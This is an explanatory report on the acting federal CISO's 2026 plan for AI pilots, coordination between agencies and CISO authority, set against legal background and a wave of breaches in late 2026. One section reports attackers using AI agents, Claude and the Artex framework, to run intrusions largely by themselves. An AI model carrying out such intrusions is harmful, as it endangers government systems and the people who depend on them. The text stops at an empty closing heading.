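# Michael Duffy's February 2026 plan for AI pilots and federal cyber resilience

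## What Duffy announced and who is responsible for federal cybersecurity

The federal chief information security officer (CISO) leads cybersecurity policy for the US government's civilian agencies. The post is in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets security policy for those agencies. On 19 February 2026, Michael Duffy, the acting CISO, spoke at CyberTalks, a Washington conference for officials and security companies. He described three efforts to protect government networks: better coordination between agencies, more authority for the security chiefs of individual agencies, and pilots of artificial intelligence (AI) tools for cyber defense.

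The public account of the speech comes from one news story, FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’* (2026). No recording or transcript appears to be public. FedScoop belongs to Scoop News Group, which runs CyberTalks, and its reporter, Madison Alder, quotes only Duffy. A draft of CyberTalks' *Agenda* scheduled him for ten minutes at the end of the program, under the title "The 2026 Roadmap for Federal Cybersecurity". A talk that short leaves little room for detail, so the short news story is probably a fair record of its outline, but it is a poor basis for judging what Duffy left out.

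To justify the plan, Duffy argued that most existing policy grew out of responses to major security failures of the past decade and does not account for the risks that arise when attackers and defenders both have AI. "We can't wait for the next crisis to inspire our action," he told the audience. The previous September, according to FedScoop's *Acting federal cyber chief outlines his three priorities for the next year* (2025), he had cited as examples the 2015 breach of sensitive data at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software.

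The SolarWinds attack, which compromised at least nine federal agencies, fits the pattern he had in mind. Matt House, a program manager, said the lesson was that the government could not coordinate a response because it lacked a common picture of what was happening across its networks (Starks, 2026, *What’s next for CISA's CDM program*). Years of work on shared monitoring followed.

The argument is stronger on the speed of attacks than on how they work. Attackers using AI usually still get in through a software flaw or a stolen password, and the rules that followed earlier breaches address both. AI changes how fast attackers can work and how many targets they can attack at once. Duffy had described the same conditions to agency leaders a month earlier.

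That meeting belongs to the first line of work, coordination, and is the only completed action Duffy described in the speech. In January 2026 he brought together more than 60 people from civilian agencies for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an emergency instead of acting it out. They included agency CISOs and the directors of security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. Duffy complained that agencies cannot keep responding to a massive incident by exchanging emails, PDF files and phone calls. He said work had already begun on some of the improvements suggested at the meeting, but FedScoop's story contains no example, so his statement is the only support for that claim.

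Duffy said leaders were looking to "empower the CISO role to make strategic decisions in a moment's notice", referring to chief information security officers. He meant both routine decisions, such as those on budgets and strategic plans, and decisions made during a disaster. As part of this effort, leaders would consider redundant or inadequate tools, newer technology, and shared services such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), which supplies agencies with security tools and dashboards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs CDM. FedScoop did not report any new legal power for CISOs or a date for granting one.

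In February 2026, officials were still identifying what Duffy called a "small set" of cybersecurity uses for AI pilots, which are limited trials of a tool before wider use. He wanted agencies to test what might work, see whether it would carry over from one agency to the next, and build a longer plan on the results. The effort followed a "federal AI sprint" on general government uses, led by Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer (CIO). FedScoop's story does not identify a tool, vendor, agency or budget for the cybersecurity pilots, and it gives no indication that any of them had begun.

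### What defenders do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or their setup that lets an attacker do something the owner didn't intend, such as read files without a password. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The software's maker writes the patch, but each organization has to install it on its own machines, which stay open to attack until it does. Organizations often delay because installing a patch can require taking a system offline or can break another program that relied on the old version.

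Monitoring tools scan for signs that someone is using a flaw or a stolen password, and they send an automatic alert when something looks suspicious. Analysts in the SOC then work out whether the danger is real. A login from a foreign country, for example, may be an intruder or an employee on holiday. If the danger is real, incident response begins. The team establishes how far the intruder got, cuts off the intruder's access, removes whatever the intruder left behind and restores the systems. Federal law defines "incident" broadly, covering any event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as violations of security policy.

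Every one of these tasks happens inside a particular agency, on machines which that agency controls. Duffy's office performs none of them.

### Who does what under FISMA

Congress divided responsibility for federal cybersecurity in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. The director of OMB oversees agencies' security policies and practices. The director develops policies and standards, requires agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the harm a breach would cause, and reports to Congress by 1 March each year on how well these measures are working. The director can also hold an agency accountable for falling short, including through its budget.

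The secretary of homeland security is responsible for carrying out the policy, acting through CISA and in consultation with OMB. The secretary's main instrument is the binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code defines as a compulsory direction to an agency to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. A directive must be consistent with OMB's policies, and the OMB director may revise or repeal one that is not. If there is a substantial threat to an agency's security, the secretary may issue an emergency directive, which can require the head of the agency to take any lawful action in operating a system. Congress requires the secretary to choose the least intrusive means and keep the emergency directive in force for the shortest practicable time.

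CISA also operates the government's central incident center, and since a 2021 amendment it may search civilian agencies' systems for intruders with or without their advance permission. Much of its other help depends on a request. If an agency asks, CISA can install and maintain monitoring technology there, or even operate the agency's whole security program.

Each agency remains responsible for securing the systems it owns. Under section 3554 of the U.S. Code (2018), the agency head gives the agency's CIO the authority to ensure compliance. The CIO designates a senior information security officer, commonly called the CISO, to carry out the work, and reports annually to the agency head on how effective the security program is and on progress in fixing its problems. This chain of command stays within the agency and does not include OMB.

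A January 2021 law created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a separate White House office. Its head advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). OMB retains its power over agencies' security policy.

Suppose the maker of a remote-access product used by dozens of agencies discloses a serious flaw and releases a patch. CISA can issue a directive with a deadline for installing it. Staff at each agency find the affected machines and install the patch, or disconnect the machines they cannot patch. Each agency's SOC searches its records for signs that anyone exploited the flaw before it was patched. ONCD may brief the president and coordinate other departments around a common strategy. If existing rules made the problem worse, Duffy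 can draft better ones for OMB to issue. He can also call the agency CISOs together and press those whose agencies are behind, but he cannot install the patch at the Department of Agriculture or give orders to its analysts.

The federal CISO has less legal authority than the title suggests. Section 3553 assigns the powers of OMB and Homeland Security to the OMB director and the secretary, and does not mention the federal CISO, who therefore works through the OMB director's authority and through persuasion. Defense Daily's *White House Names First Federal Chief Information Security Officer* reports that the Obama administration named Gregory Touhill, a retired brigadier general, as the first federal CISO, with the task of driving cybersecurity policy, planning and implementation. He was appointed in September 2016, almost two years after FISMA became law.

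Duffy sits on several bodies where he can persuade others. According to his official CIO Council biography, *Michael Duffy*, he chairs the CISO Council, where agency CISOs meet. He is also deputy chair of the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with risky suppliers, and sits on the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agency systems. Before moving to OMB, he was CISA's associate director for capacity building, where he ran most of the tools he now has to work with from a distance. He led CDM, built the directives program and set up a shared services office that serves more than 100 agencies.

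Most of this arrangement does not apply to military and intelligence systems. FISMA's category of "national security system" covers systems used for intelligence activities, cryptology related to national security, command of military forces, and weapons. It also includes systems critical to a military or intelligence mission and systems protected by procedures for classified information. OMB still oversees compliance and reports to Congress on these systems, but its other powers under section 3553, and all of Homeland Security's, do not apply to them.

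The OMB director must delegate the authority to set policy and require protections for certain defense and intelligence systems to the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence. These are systems run by or for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on its mission. CISA's directives do not apply to them.

The boundary depends on what a system does as well as on who owns it. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel applications do not count as critical to a mission under the definition, so an ordinary administrative system at the Pentagon can remain under the general rules. Other officials are responsible for the networks that soldiers and spies depend on. Duffy has a say in those systems as one of three chairs of the committee on national security systems, but his January exercise was for civilian agencies,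 and the plan he described in February is best read as a civilian one.

### The September 2025 talks

Duffy had outlined the plan five months earlier, on 9 September 2025, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. There he set out three priorities for the coming year, which he had been discussing with the CISO Council. One, which he called "enterprise cyber defense," was for agency security chiefs to think about flaws, suppliers and incidents across the whole government as well as in their own departments. "Adversaries don't see agency lines," he said, adding that they look for a way in through the gaps between agencies. Another was operational resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it, for which he previewed a tabletop exercise. The last, securing a modern government, covered data, the public's dealings with agencies, AI, and post-quantum cryptography,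 which is encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. FedScoop noted that he gave less detail on this priority.

AI got more attention nine days later at FedTalks, another Scoop News Group event. According to CyberScoop's *Agencies increasingly dive into AI for cyber defense, acting federal CISO says* (2025), Duffy's office was working with the federal CIO to review AI's strengths and limitations. The review would assess agencies' existing defenses, explore uses of AI specific to cybersecurity, and look for ways to adopt AI quickly with safeguards. Duffy mentioned finding vulnerabilities at scale as one cybersecurity use. He also wanted agencies to respond better to incidents involving AI.

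At the same event he described an effort to "rationalize" each agency's security products by removing redundant and ineffective tools and relying more on services that many agencies share. Besides saving money, this would reduce work for security operations staff, who have to reconcile two sets of alerts when two products do the same job. A pilot is also easier to repeat at a second agency if both agencies have similar tools. However, when many agencies depend on one service, a fault in it affects all of them, a risk Duffy did not raise in the reported remarks.

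Duffy repeated most of this in his February speech. He again discussed coordination between agencies and cutting tools, and the review of AI had become a search for pilots. FedScoop's account does not mention post-quantum cryptography. His call for faster decisions by agency CISOs does not appear in reports of either September talk and seems to have been the newest part of the plan.

Progress on AI between September and February looks modest. Officials were exploring possible uses in September and identifying a small set of them in February. The February pilots were not the government's first use of AI for cyber defense, since Duffy had said in September that successful pilots were already under way within agencies. His February plan added an attempt to choose uses centrally and carry them from one agency to another.

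In September, Duffy said the government would need to update OMB Circular A-130, its basic policy on managing and securing federal information, which dated from 2016, before large-scale adoption of AI. In January 2025, President Biden had ordered an update within three years, and President Trump kept that requirement in June but specified less about the content. The circular is the clearest support for Duffy's claim that policy lags behind technology. His own office has a large part in revising it, so OMB is partly responsible for fixing the lag.

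### An acting official

Duffy has been acting federal CISO since May 2024, meaning that he carries out the duties of the post without a permanent appointment to it. Edwards (2024), in *Chris DeRusha Stepping Down as Federal CISO*, reported that he would come from CISA on a detail, a temporary assignment to another office, when his predecessor left. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Michael Duffy*, a second official biography, describes him as both "acting" and "interim". He has served in an acting capacity for about two and a half years, under two administrations.

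Duffy's predecessor, Chris DeRusha, was also deputy national cyber director for federal cybersecurity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal CISO to leave post* (2024), so he worked for both OMB and ONCD. Neither of Duffy's biographies lists a post at ONCD. If he has none, agreement between the two offices depends more on their leaders getting along than it did under DeRusha.

Duffy still appears to be acting federal CISO in December 2026. The latest firm evidence is from 15 September, when Starks reported him speaking under that title about how the government should buy future CDM tools. No successor has been announced since.

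The offices he works with have been less stable. Barbaccia, his partner in the AI review, announced that he would leave in late August 2026, and GovCIO Media's *Federal CIO Tracker* still listed the OMB CIO as "unknown" on 24 September. In November Sean Cairncross left as national cyber director. The White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026) named Davies, the Pentagon's CIO, as the choice to replace him, and Matishak wrote that she was taking over in an acting capacity. But three days later DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would run ONCD for the time being, on top of his intelligence and AI duties, while Davies sought Senate confirmation.

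Much of any government-wide change would depend on CISA's directives and services, but the agency was rebuilding after workforce cuts and had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director. *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 November that Trump's nominee to lead the agency was a security executive from the data-analysis company Palantir.

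## How agencies coordinate during a government-wide attack

Duffy used a January 2026 tabletop exercise to find out how civilian agencies would act together if attackers hit many of them at once. The more than 60 participants discussed their protocols and procedures, looking for overlaps, gaps and weaknesses that could matter when attacks come faster and reach more targets. FedScoop reported that Duffy called the meeting a "first" for the government, but that can be true only in a narrow sense, because the Department of Homeland Security has run a national exercise called Cyber Storm, which includes federal agencies, since 2006. The January exercise may have been new in bringing agency CISOs and SOC directors into the same discussion.

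In September 2025, Duffy had said that the CISO Council would hold an exercise within about a month. According to FedScoop, he wanted a "frank conversation" about readiness, covering processes as well as technology. He wanted to find out whether agencies had the right people on call for an incident that needed several agencies to work together, and whether their leaders knew what that collaboration should look like. Duffy said the answers would help him see where policy had to change. The January meeting may have been the same exercise, possibly delayed by the government shutdown of October and November 2025. But no public account connects the two, and they may have been separate events.

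The exercise's scenario and findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it was hard enough to expose real problems or whether agencies fixed the ones it exposed.

### Attacks that mostly run themselves

Duffy argues for faster coordination because attacks move quickly when AI does much of the work. Three months before his speech, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, including government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the passwords Claude listed as found sometimes did not work.

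By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer needed a state's resources to mount such an attack. In July a developer posted a free program called Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub, saying it was for authorized security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them with little further help. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers were using Artex by August. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles open to the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

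The most important figure for Duffy's plan is how long an attack takes. The FBI says some intrusions using Artex went from the choice of a target to privileged access, meaning an administrator's control of a system, in under three hours. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) attributes the same figure to Canadian officials, so the two governments may be describing the same cases. A typical intrusion may take longer than these fast cases, but many organizations need more than three hours to get the right people onto a call.

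Attackers have already used such tools against the agencies Duffy oversees. In an alert dated 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA reported responding to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had hit. Greig wrote that private firms that help victims recover had told Reuters they saw 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. This suggests a broad rise in breaches but does not show how much of the rise AI caused.

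CISA found that the tools rely on the same techniques and flaws as before. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, made the same point in September, saying that the measures that would stop attacks over the next 18 months were those that "would have prevented the attacks of yesterday" (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Amazon reported a possible exception, in which Chinese hackers used a similar tool, Cairn, while breaching several universities in Asia and allegedly discovered a previously unknown flaw with it.

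If Bilnoski is right, an agency with limited money might do better to spend it on basic defenses than on coordination. But coordination complements those defenses. One attacker can now try the same method on many agencies in a single night, so what the first victim learns is valuable to the others if it reaches them before the attacker does.

### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose that an attacker directs AI agents at a web portal product which a dozen agencies use to let the public file forms.

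The first alert comes at one agency at two in the morning. Its monitoring tools detect a burst of requests to the portal, and then a server starts sending data to an address it has never contacted before. CISA lists both as signs of an AI-run intrusion, along with security tools that have stopped working. The analyst on duty has to decide whether the danger is real, then find someone with the authority to take the portal offline, who may not be the CISO. CISA advises agencies to name the people with that authority, and to approve and test the containment steps, before an attack. An agency that hasn't done this may spend the first hour making phone calls.

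FISMA then requires agencies to notify CISA's incident center. CISA's guidelines have for years given them one hour from when their security team identifies the incident. If the incident is "major", the agency must also notify Congress within seven days. A report written in the first hour is bound to be short on detail. It might contain a time, the name of a system and a guess. The rest tends to follow by phone and email. CISA's analysts ask for logs, the agency looks for somebody who can export them, and a summary arrives as a PDF. By then, two more agencies may have found the same intruder and described it in different words.

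CISA's analysts now have to recognize that the three reports describe one attack. They compare the logs, pick out indicators of compromise (traces an intruder leaves behind, such as internet addresses and file names), and try to identify the flaw that let the intruder in. CISA can then search other civilian agencies for the same traces. A hurried cleanup can destroy the evidence this work depends on. Restarting a server, for instance, erases its memory, which is one reason CISA urges agencies to practice collecting disk images and memory captures.

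The secretary of homeland security may then issue an emergency directive. Congress created that power in December 2015, a few months after the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The same legislative package included a law on sharing threat information with companies.

The government used this power in response to the SolarWinds attack. On 13 December 2020, the day the compromise became public, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or shut down the affected software by noon the next day. The intruders had begun sending out tampered updates nine months earlier, in March. A private security company, FireEye, found them after they broke into its own network. The Justice Department later acknowledged that it had noticed suspicious traffic from the software in May, but nobody recognized at the time that the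 problem went far beyond one department.

SolarWinds therefore supports Duffy's argument for comparing notes early more than it supports his complaint about emails. Sending out indicators faster would have saved little time in December, but a better way to combine odd observations from different agencies might have saved months.

### Replacing the PDF file

The last step is to send what CISA has learned to every agency. If the indicators arrive in an email or PDF, someone at each agency has to copy out the addresses and enter them into the monitoring tools. A hundred agencies repeat this work at different speeds and with different mistakes, and an agency whose specialist is asleep may not start until the next morning.

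Machine-readable sharing uses a structured record instead of a document. The usual format, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), has a labeled field for each piece of information, including the pattern to look for, the dates it becomes valid and expires, and how confident the sender is. A companion standard, TAXII, sets out how one computer requests these records from another. An agency's system can contact CISA's server every few minutes, collect new records and pass them to the agency's monitoring tools. These tools look for the pattern in current traffic and can also search old logs for signs of an earlier intrusion.

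Homeland Security already opened a service for exchanging threat data between computer systems, Automated Indicator Sharing, in 2016. Duffy's complaint about emails, calls and PDF files is therefore less about missing technology than about people falling back on their everyday tools in an emergency. A data feed can send out an address to look for, but somebody still has to call another agency to ask whether it can turn off a public service.

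The FBI's recent warnings have the drawbacks Duffy described. The bureau issued its November alert on Artex as a PDF. Its next warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came out on 5 December as a web page listing internet addresses. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Each address has brackets around its last dot, a common precaution against accidental clicks, and a program has to remove the brackets before it can use the list. Both warnings were for the public as well as agencies, so a readable document made sense, and agencies may have received the same data in another form.

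Responding quickly can also disrupt legitimate services. The FBI advises organizations to investigate the addresses before blocking them, because attackers often rent space from cloud companies, and an address that was malicious in October may belong to a harmless business by December. If every agency blocked each new entry automatically, one bad entry could cut the whole government off from a legitimate service within minutes. A sensible compromise would be to automate the search for indicators and leave most blocking decisions to a person. This would be slower, but it would keep one agency's error from spreading to the others.

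Indicators also lose value when attackers can easily change them. The FBI notes that attackers may alter or fake the label their software presents to a website after the first stage of an attack. Descriptions of behavior, such as the FBI notice's examples of rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords, stay useful longer. But turning such a description into a rule that works on every agency's tools is harder for defenders than searching for an address.

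### The information-sharing law

Agencies report incidents to CISA under FISMA, which has no expiry date. A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA), gives legal protection to companies that share threat data with the government or with one another. Companies often see an attack before any agency does, as FireEye did in 2020, so the government's defense depends partly on their willingness to report it.

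The cyber information-sharing law was in force on 5 December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between letting it lapse and renewing it for short periods. The latest renewal, which set the 11 December expiry date, was part of a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

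Business groups and the administration's cyber officials support a longer renewal. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill. They argued that AI had sharply shortened the time between finding a weakness and using it in an attack, and that companies share information quickly only when they are certain of their legal position. The House version of the bill contains the extension, but the Senate version does not.

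The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will accept one only if it restricts past practices at the agency CISA that he regards as threats to free speech. The administration says it has already ended the agency's work against disinformation. Biden officials deny that this work limited speech and say they had stopped it themselves.

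Another lapse would not stop agencies from warning one another or companies from volunteering information. But the companies' lawyers would probably want to review the information first, which can easily take longer than a three-hour intrusion.

### The breaches of late 2026

Within ten months of Duffy's speech, the government faced the kind of pressure he had warned about. Greig lists Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture among the departments that disclosed breaches in the weeks before 1 December. The FBI, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the federal courts also had breaches. Markovic (2026), in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty*, adds Homeland Security.

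Duffy's plan covers only part of that list. The courts are outside the executive branch, and many Pentagon and intelligence agency systems are exempt from the civilian rules. The relevant cases are Treasury, Transportation, Justice, Agriculture and Homeland Security. Officials have not publicly linked the incidents to a single campaign. They could be the work of one attacker, or of several in the same season. Several attackers would put less strain on a system for spotting common patterns but more on the staff.

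One of the better-documented breaches was at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and passes the intelligence to law enforcement. On the evening of 24 November, FinCEN announced that someone had gained unauthorized access to "a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some systems offline. The FBI and CISA joined the investigation, according to a spokesperson cited in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). Investigators had found no evidence that the intruder reached the database of bank reports or the one that records who owns companies.

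The disruption went well beyond FinCEN's staff. Markovic inferred from the agency's order that the disruption had affected a channel banks use to submit reports, and services for reporting company ownership. FinCEN gave affected filers until 30 December to submit anything due between 18 November and 29 December. It also asked banks to call a hotline if they needed to get a suspicious activity report to law enforcement. The hotline helped FinCEN keep working, which is part of what Duffy means by resilience.

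Judging by the dates, the trouble seems to have begun up to six days before the public announcement. FinCEN may still have told CISA promptly, because an agency can report privately long before it tells the public. Coordination depends on how quickly an agency tells CISA, and nobody has published that interval for FinCEN or the other breaches. Without it, the number of breaches is a poor test of Duffy's plan, because better coordination might have protected the second agency but would not have kept the first intruder out.

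FinCEN has not identified the attacker or said whether AI was involved. The link to AI is stronger for the breach of an unclassified open-source intelligence system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The New York Times and Nextgov reported that the hackers allegedly used Artex. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said no other systems were at risk at that point.

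A wave of outages in November raised the same suspicion, though with less reason. Within days of the FBI's first Artex warning, Microsoft's office software failed, aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours, and several large banks had problems. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that, as of 17 November, officials had not connected any of these disruptions to Artex or to cyberattacks.

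Congress took up the FinCEN breach on 1 December, when the heads of three financial regulators and a vice chair of the Federal Reserve assured a House committee that they were protecting their systems. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said his agency draws on the Treasury's security resources because it is a Treasury bureau. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the breach partly on a rollback of guardrails. Her criticism was political, and both it and the regulators' assurances were general.

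On the same day, FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step approach whose aims include helping organizations respond faster and streamlining reporting. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that Patel wants possible intrusions to reach people who can respond at once. Countershift could help agencies as well as companies, provided the FBI promptly passes the reports it receives to CISA. Otherwise, having a second place to report incidents will make it harder to see that several of them are part of one attack.

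### Turnover at the top and shortages below

The national cyber director changed in the middle of these breaches. Clayton was running ONCD by 23 November, a day before news broke that hackers had breached a system used by his intelligence office.

In *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026), a former senior cyber official said "We have no cyber leadership team in place" and blamed constant turnover under Trump. A former CISA official said the November outages had exposed weaknesses in how the administration communicates about cybersecurity, but expected Davies to speak well on the subject. Both officials were anonymous, and neither gave an example of a response that the turnover had delayed.

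The White House rejected the criticism. Spokesperson Liz Huston said the president had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority", pointed to the nomination of Davies and a new AI task force, and described a "whole-of-government approach" to keeping digital infrastructure secure. A senior administration official added that Clayton's other jobs overlap with cybersecurity. The White House also says it is reorganizing its operational and policy structure for cyber, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The White House makes a fair case that Clayton is qualified to fill in, but its answer on turnover is weaker, since a reorganization gives agencies another change to absorb during an emergency.

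For an agency responding to an intrusion, the number of analysts at CISA probably matters more than the vacancy at ONCD, because CISA takes incident reports and ONCD does not. CISA lost staff to widespread buyouts and layoffs early in Trump's second term. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* that CISA was preparing in June to hire hundreds of people. By late November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and acting director Nick Andersen planned at least 600 more hires. Candidates cannot analyze FinCEN's logs while they wait for clearance, and new analysts will need time to get to know the agencies' systems and staff.

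Michael LoSapio, the nominee for permanent director of CISA, faced opposition from senators of both parties. Democrat Richard Blumenthal called him "completely lacking" in independence and objectivity, and Elissa Slotkin, also a Democrat, said he had failed to make the case for more resources against growing threats. CISA's spokesperson defended LoSapio's technical expertise and leadership.

CISA was also "nowhere to be seen" in the AI task force that Huston cited, wrote Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. President Trump announced the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force" and led by Clayton, on 4 October. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups over AI's security risks. CISA's omission does not change any agency's duty to report to it.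 But if AI companies take warnings about attackers' use of their models to the task force first, CISA's analysts will get them secondhand.

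## What authority an agency security chief has

CISA can warn an agency within minutes, but someone at the agency needs the authority to act on the warning. Duffy wants that person to be the agency's CISO. In the February remarks FedScoop reported, he included both administrative and emergency decisions but did not say whether Congress, OMB or the agencies would grant the authority. Much of that authority would not require a new law, because Congress left agencies considerable discretion over what their CISOs may do.

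### What the statute says

Under FISMA, an agency CISO is the "senior agency information security officer." Section 3554 of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*, requires the officer to have suitable professional qualifications and information security as a primary duty. The officer also heads an office with "the mission and resources" to help the agency comply, though Congress did not specify the amount of resources.

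The CISO's authority comes from the CIO, who gets it from the agency head. Section 3554 does not specify whom the CISO reports to, although this arrangement suggests it is the CIO. Section 3506 of the U.S. Code requires the CIO to report directly to the agency head. An agency could probably have its CISO report to the agency head as well, but the CISO would still be carrying out the CIO's responsibilities.

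The agency head remains responsible for protecting the agency's information and for fitting security into its strategic, operational and budget planning. The senior officials who run programs must assess the risk to the systems under their control, decide how much protection those systems need, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level at reasonable cost. The agency head must ensure that they do this as the CIO directs.

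That last requirement is the most useful to a CISO, who can press a reluctant bureau in the CIO's name if the CIO agrees. Section 3554 doesn't give the CISO a veto over spending or express power to disconnect a system.

An agency head or CIO could "empower" a CISO immediately by signing a written delegation, but a successor could withdraw it. OMB guidance would apply to every civilian agency and probably last longer. Only Congress could give CISOs authority that their superiors could not withdraw.

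### What the Government Accountability Office found

The fullest public study of the post is now ten years old. For *Federal Chief Information Security Officers* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed policies at 24 agencies and surveyed their CISOs. It found that 13 agencies had not fully defined the CISO's role as FISMA required. Some policies, for example, gave the CISO no part in ensuring that the agency tested its defenses, had procedures for responding to incidents, or could restore its systems after a disruption.

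The CISOs' most common complaint was competing priorities between operations and security, which 18 of the 24 said limited their authority to a large or moderate extent. Thirteen said the same about coordinating with component organizations (the bureaus inside a department), and 12 about overseeing people who did not report to them directly. Ten called their place in the hierarchy a large or moderate problem, and nine said it was no problem.

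CISOs have an interest in saying that they need more authority, so the survey is weak evidence of how much they lacked, but better evidence of where they met resistance. If the main problem was conflict with the people who run services, moving the CISO up a level in the agency would not have fixed it everywhere. The CIOs above them were in a similar position. Two years later, GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) reported that none of the 24 agencies had policies that fully addressed the CIO's role.

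These findings describe agencies as they were under earlier administrations. All 13 agencies have since carried out the 33 recommendations GAO addressed to them. The Treasury had the most, seven, and GAO confirmed all of them in fiscal year 2017. The Department of Transportation took until February 2025 to satisfy GAO on its last one. However, GAO closed these recommendations mostly by checking that a policy document now described the CISO's role, which does not show whether a CISO can prevail in a dispute with a bureau chief.

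One recommendation, addressed to OMB, was still open when GAO last updated its status in March 2025. GAO wanted OMB to issue guidance clarifying the CISO's role, ensuring senior officials carry out their own security duties, and holding staff accountable for following the security program. OMB partly agreed but did not intend to issue the guidance directly, and GAO said OMB had not provided enough evidence that it had met the recommendation some other way.

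Duffy works at OMB, which could close this gap. Guidance of this kind would be an obvious way to begin empowering CISOs, and OMB already has the legal power to write it, but none appears to have come out since his speech. OMB's *Memoranda 2026* (2026) lists nine memos issued from 3 February to 24 June, and none of their titles mentions CISOs. A May memo on logging, the records that systems keep of what happens on them, does require CISOs to submit their agencies' logging plans to CISA and OMB, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). CISOs are therefore answerable for the plans, but the memo doesn't give them the money to carry them out.

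### Budgets and duplicate tools

Duffy's effort to remove duplicate security tools shows how much a CISO depends on others for administrative decisions. Suppose three bureaus in a department each pay for their own product to monitor laptops. The CISO's staff would list the products, the machines each one covers and the dates the contracts end. They would look for gaps as well as overlaps, since all three products might monitor laptops while none monitors the department's cloud servers. Before the old contracts lapse, they would run the product they want to keep beside the others for a few weeks to see whether it detects the same suspicious activity, because removing a tool too early would leave machines unmonitored.

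Getting the bureaus to agree may be harder than the technical work. A bureau that paid for a product out of its own budget and trained its analysts on it has good reasons to keep it. The CISO can recommend a change, but the CIO has the authority to direct it, and a bureau chief may take the dispute to the agency head.

Recent policy has expanded the CIO's role in these decisions. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), a memo dated 31 March, requires CIOs to report the technology contracts they approve. According to *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the reports were due monthly from May to October, and CIOs must advise agency heads on whether to continue, change or end a program. The memo also requires agencies to share purchasing data, which could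 help a CISO learn that another department pays less for the same product or already has a license that others could join.

In January 2026, OMB also gave agencies more discretion by withdrawing two Biden-era memos on the security of the software they buy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this as a move away from a standard, government-wide approach. CISOs gain influence if their agency heads let them set the new requirements. But the change fits poorly with the rest of Duffy's plan, because a tool is harder for two agencies to share when they set different security requirements for its maker.

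In September 2025, Duffy said the work on duplicate tools was already under way. No count of tools removed or money saved appears to be public, so it is unclear how far the work has progressed.

### Taking a payment system offline

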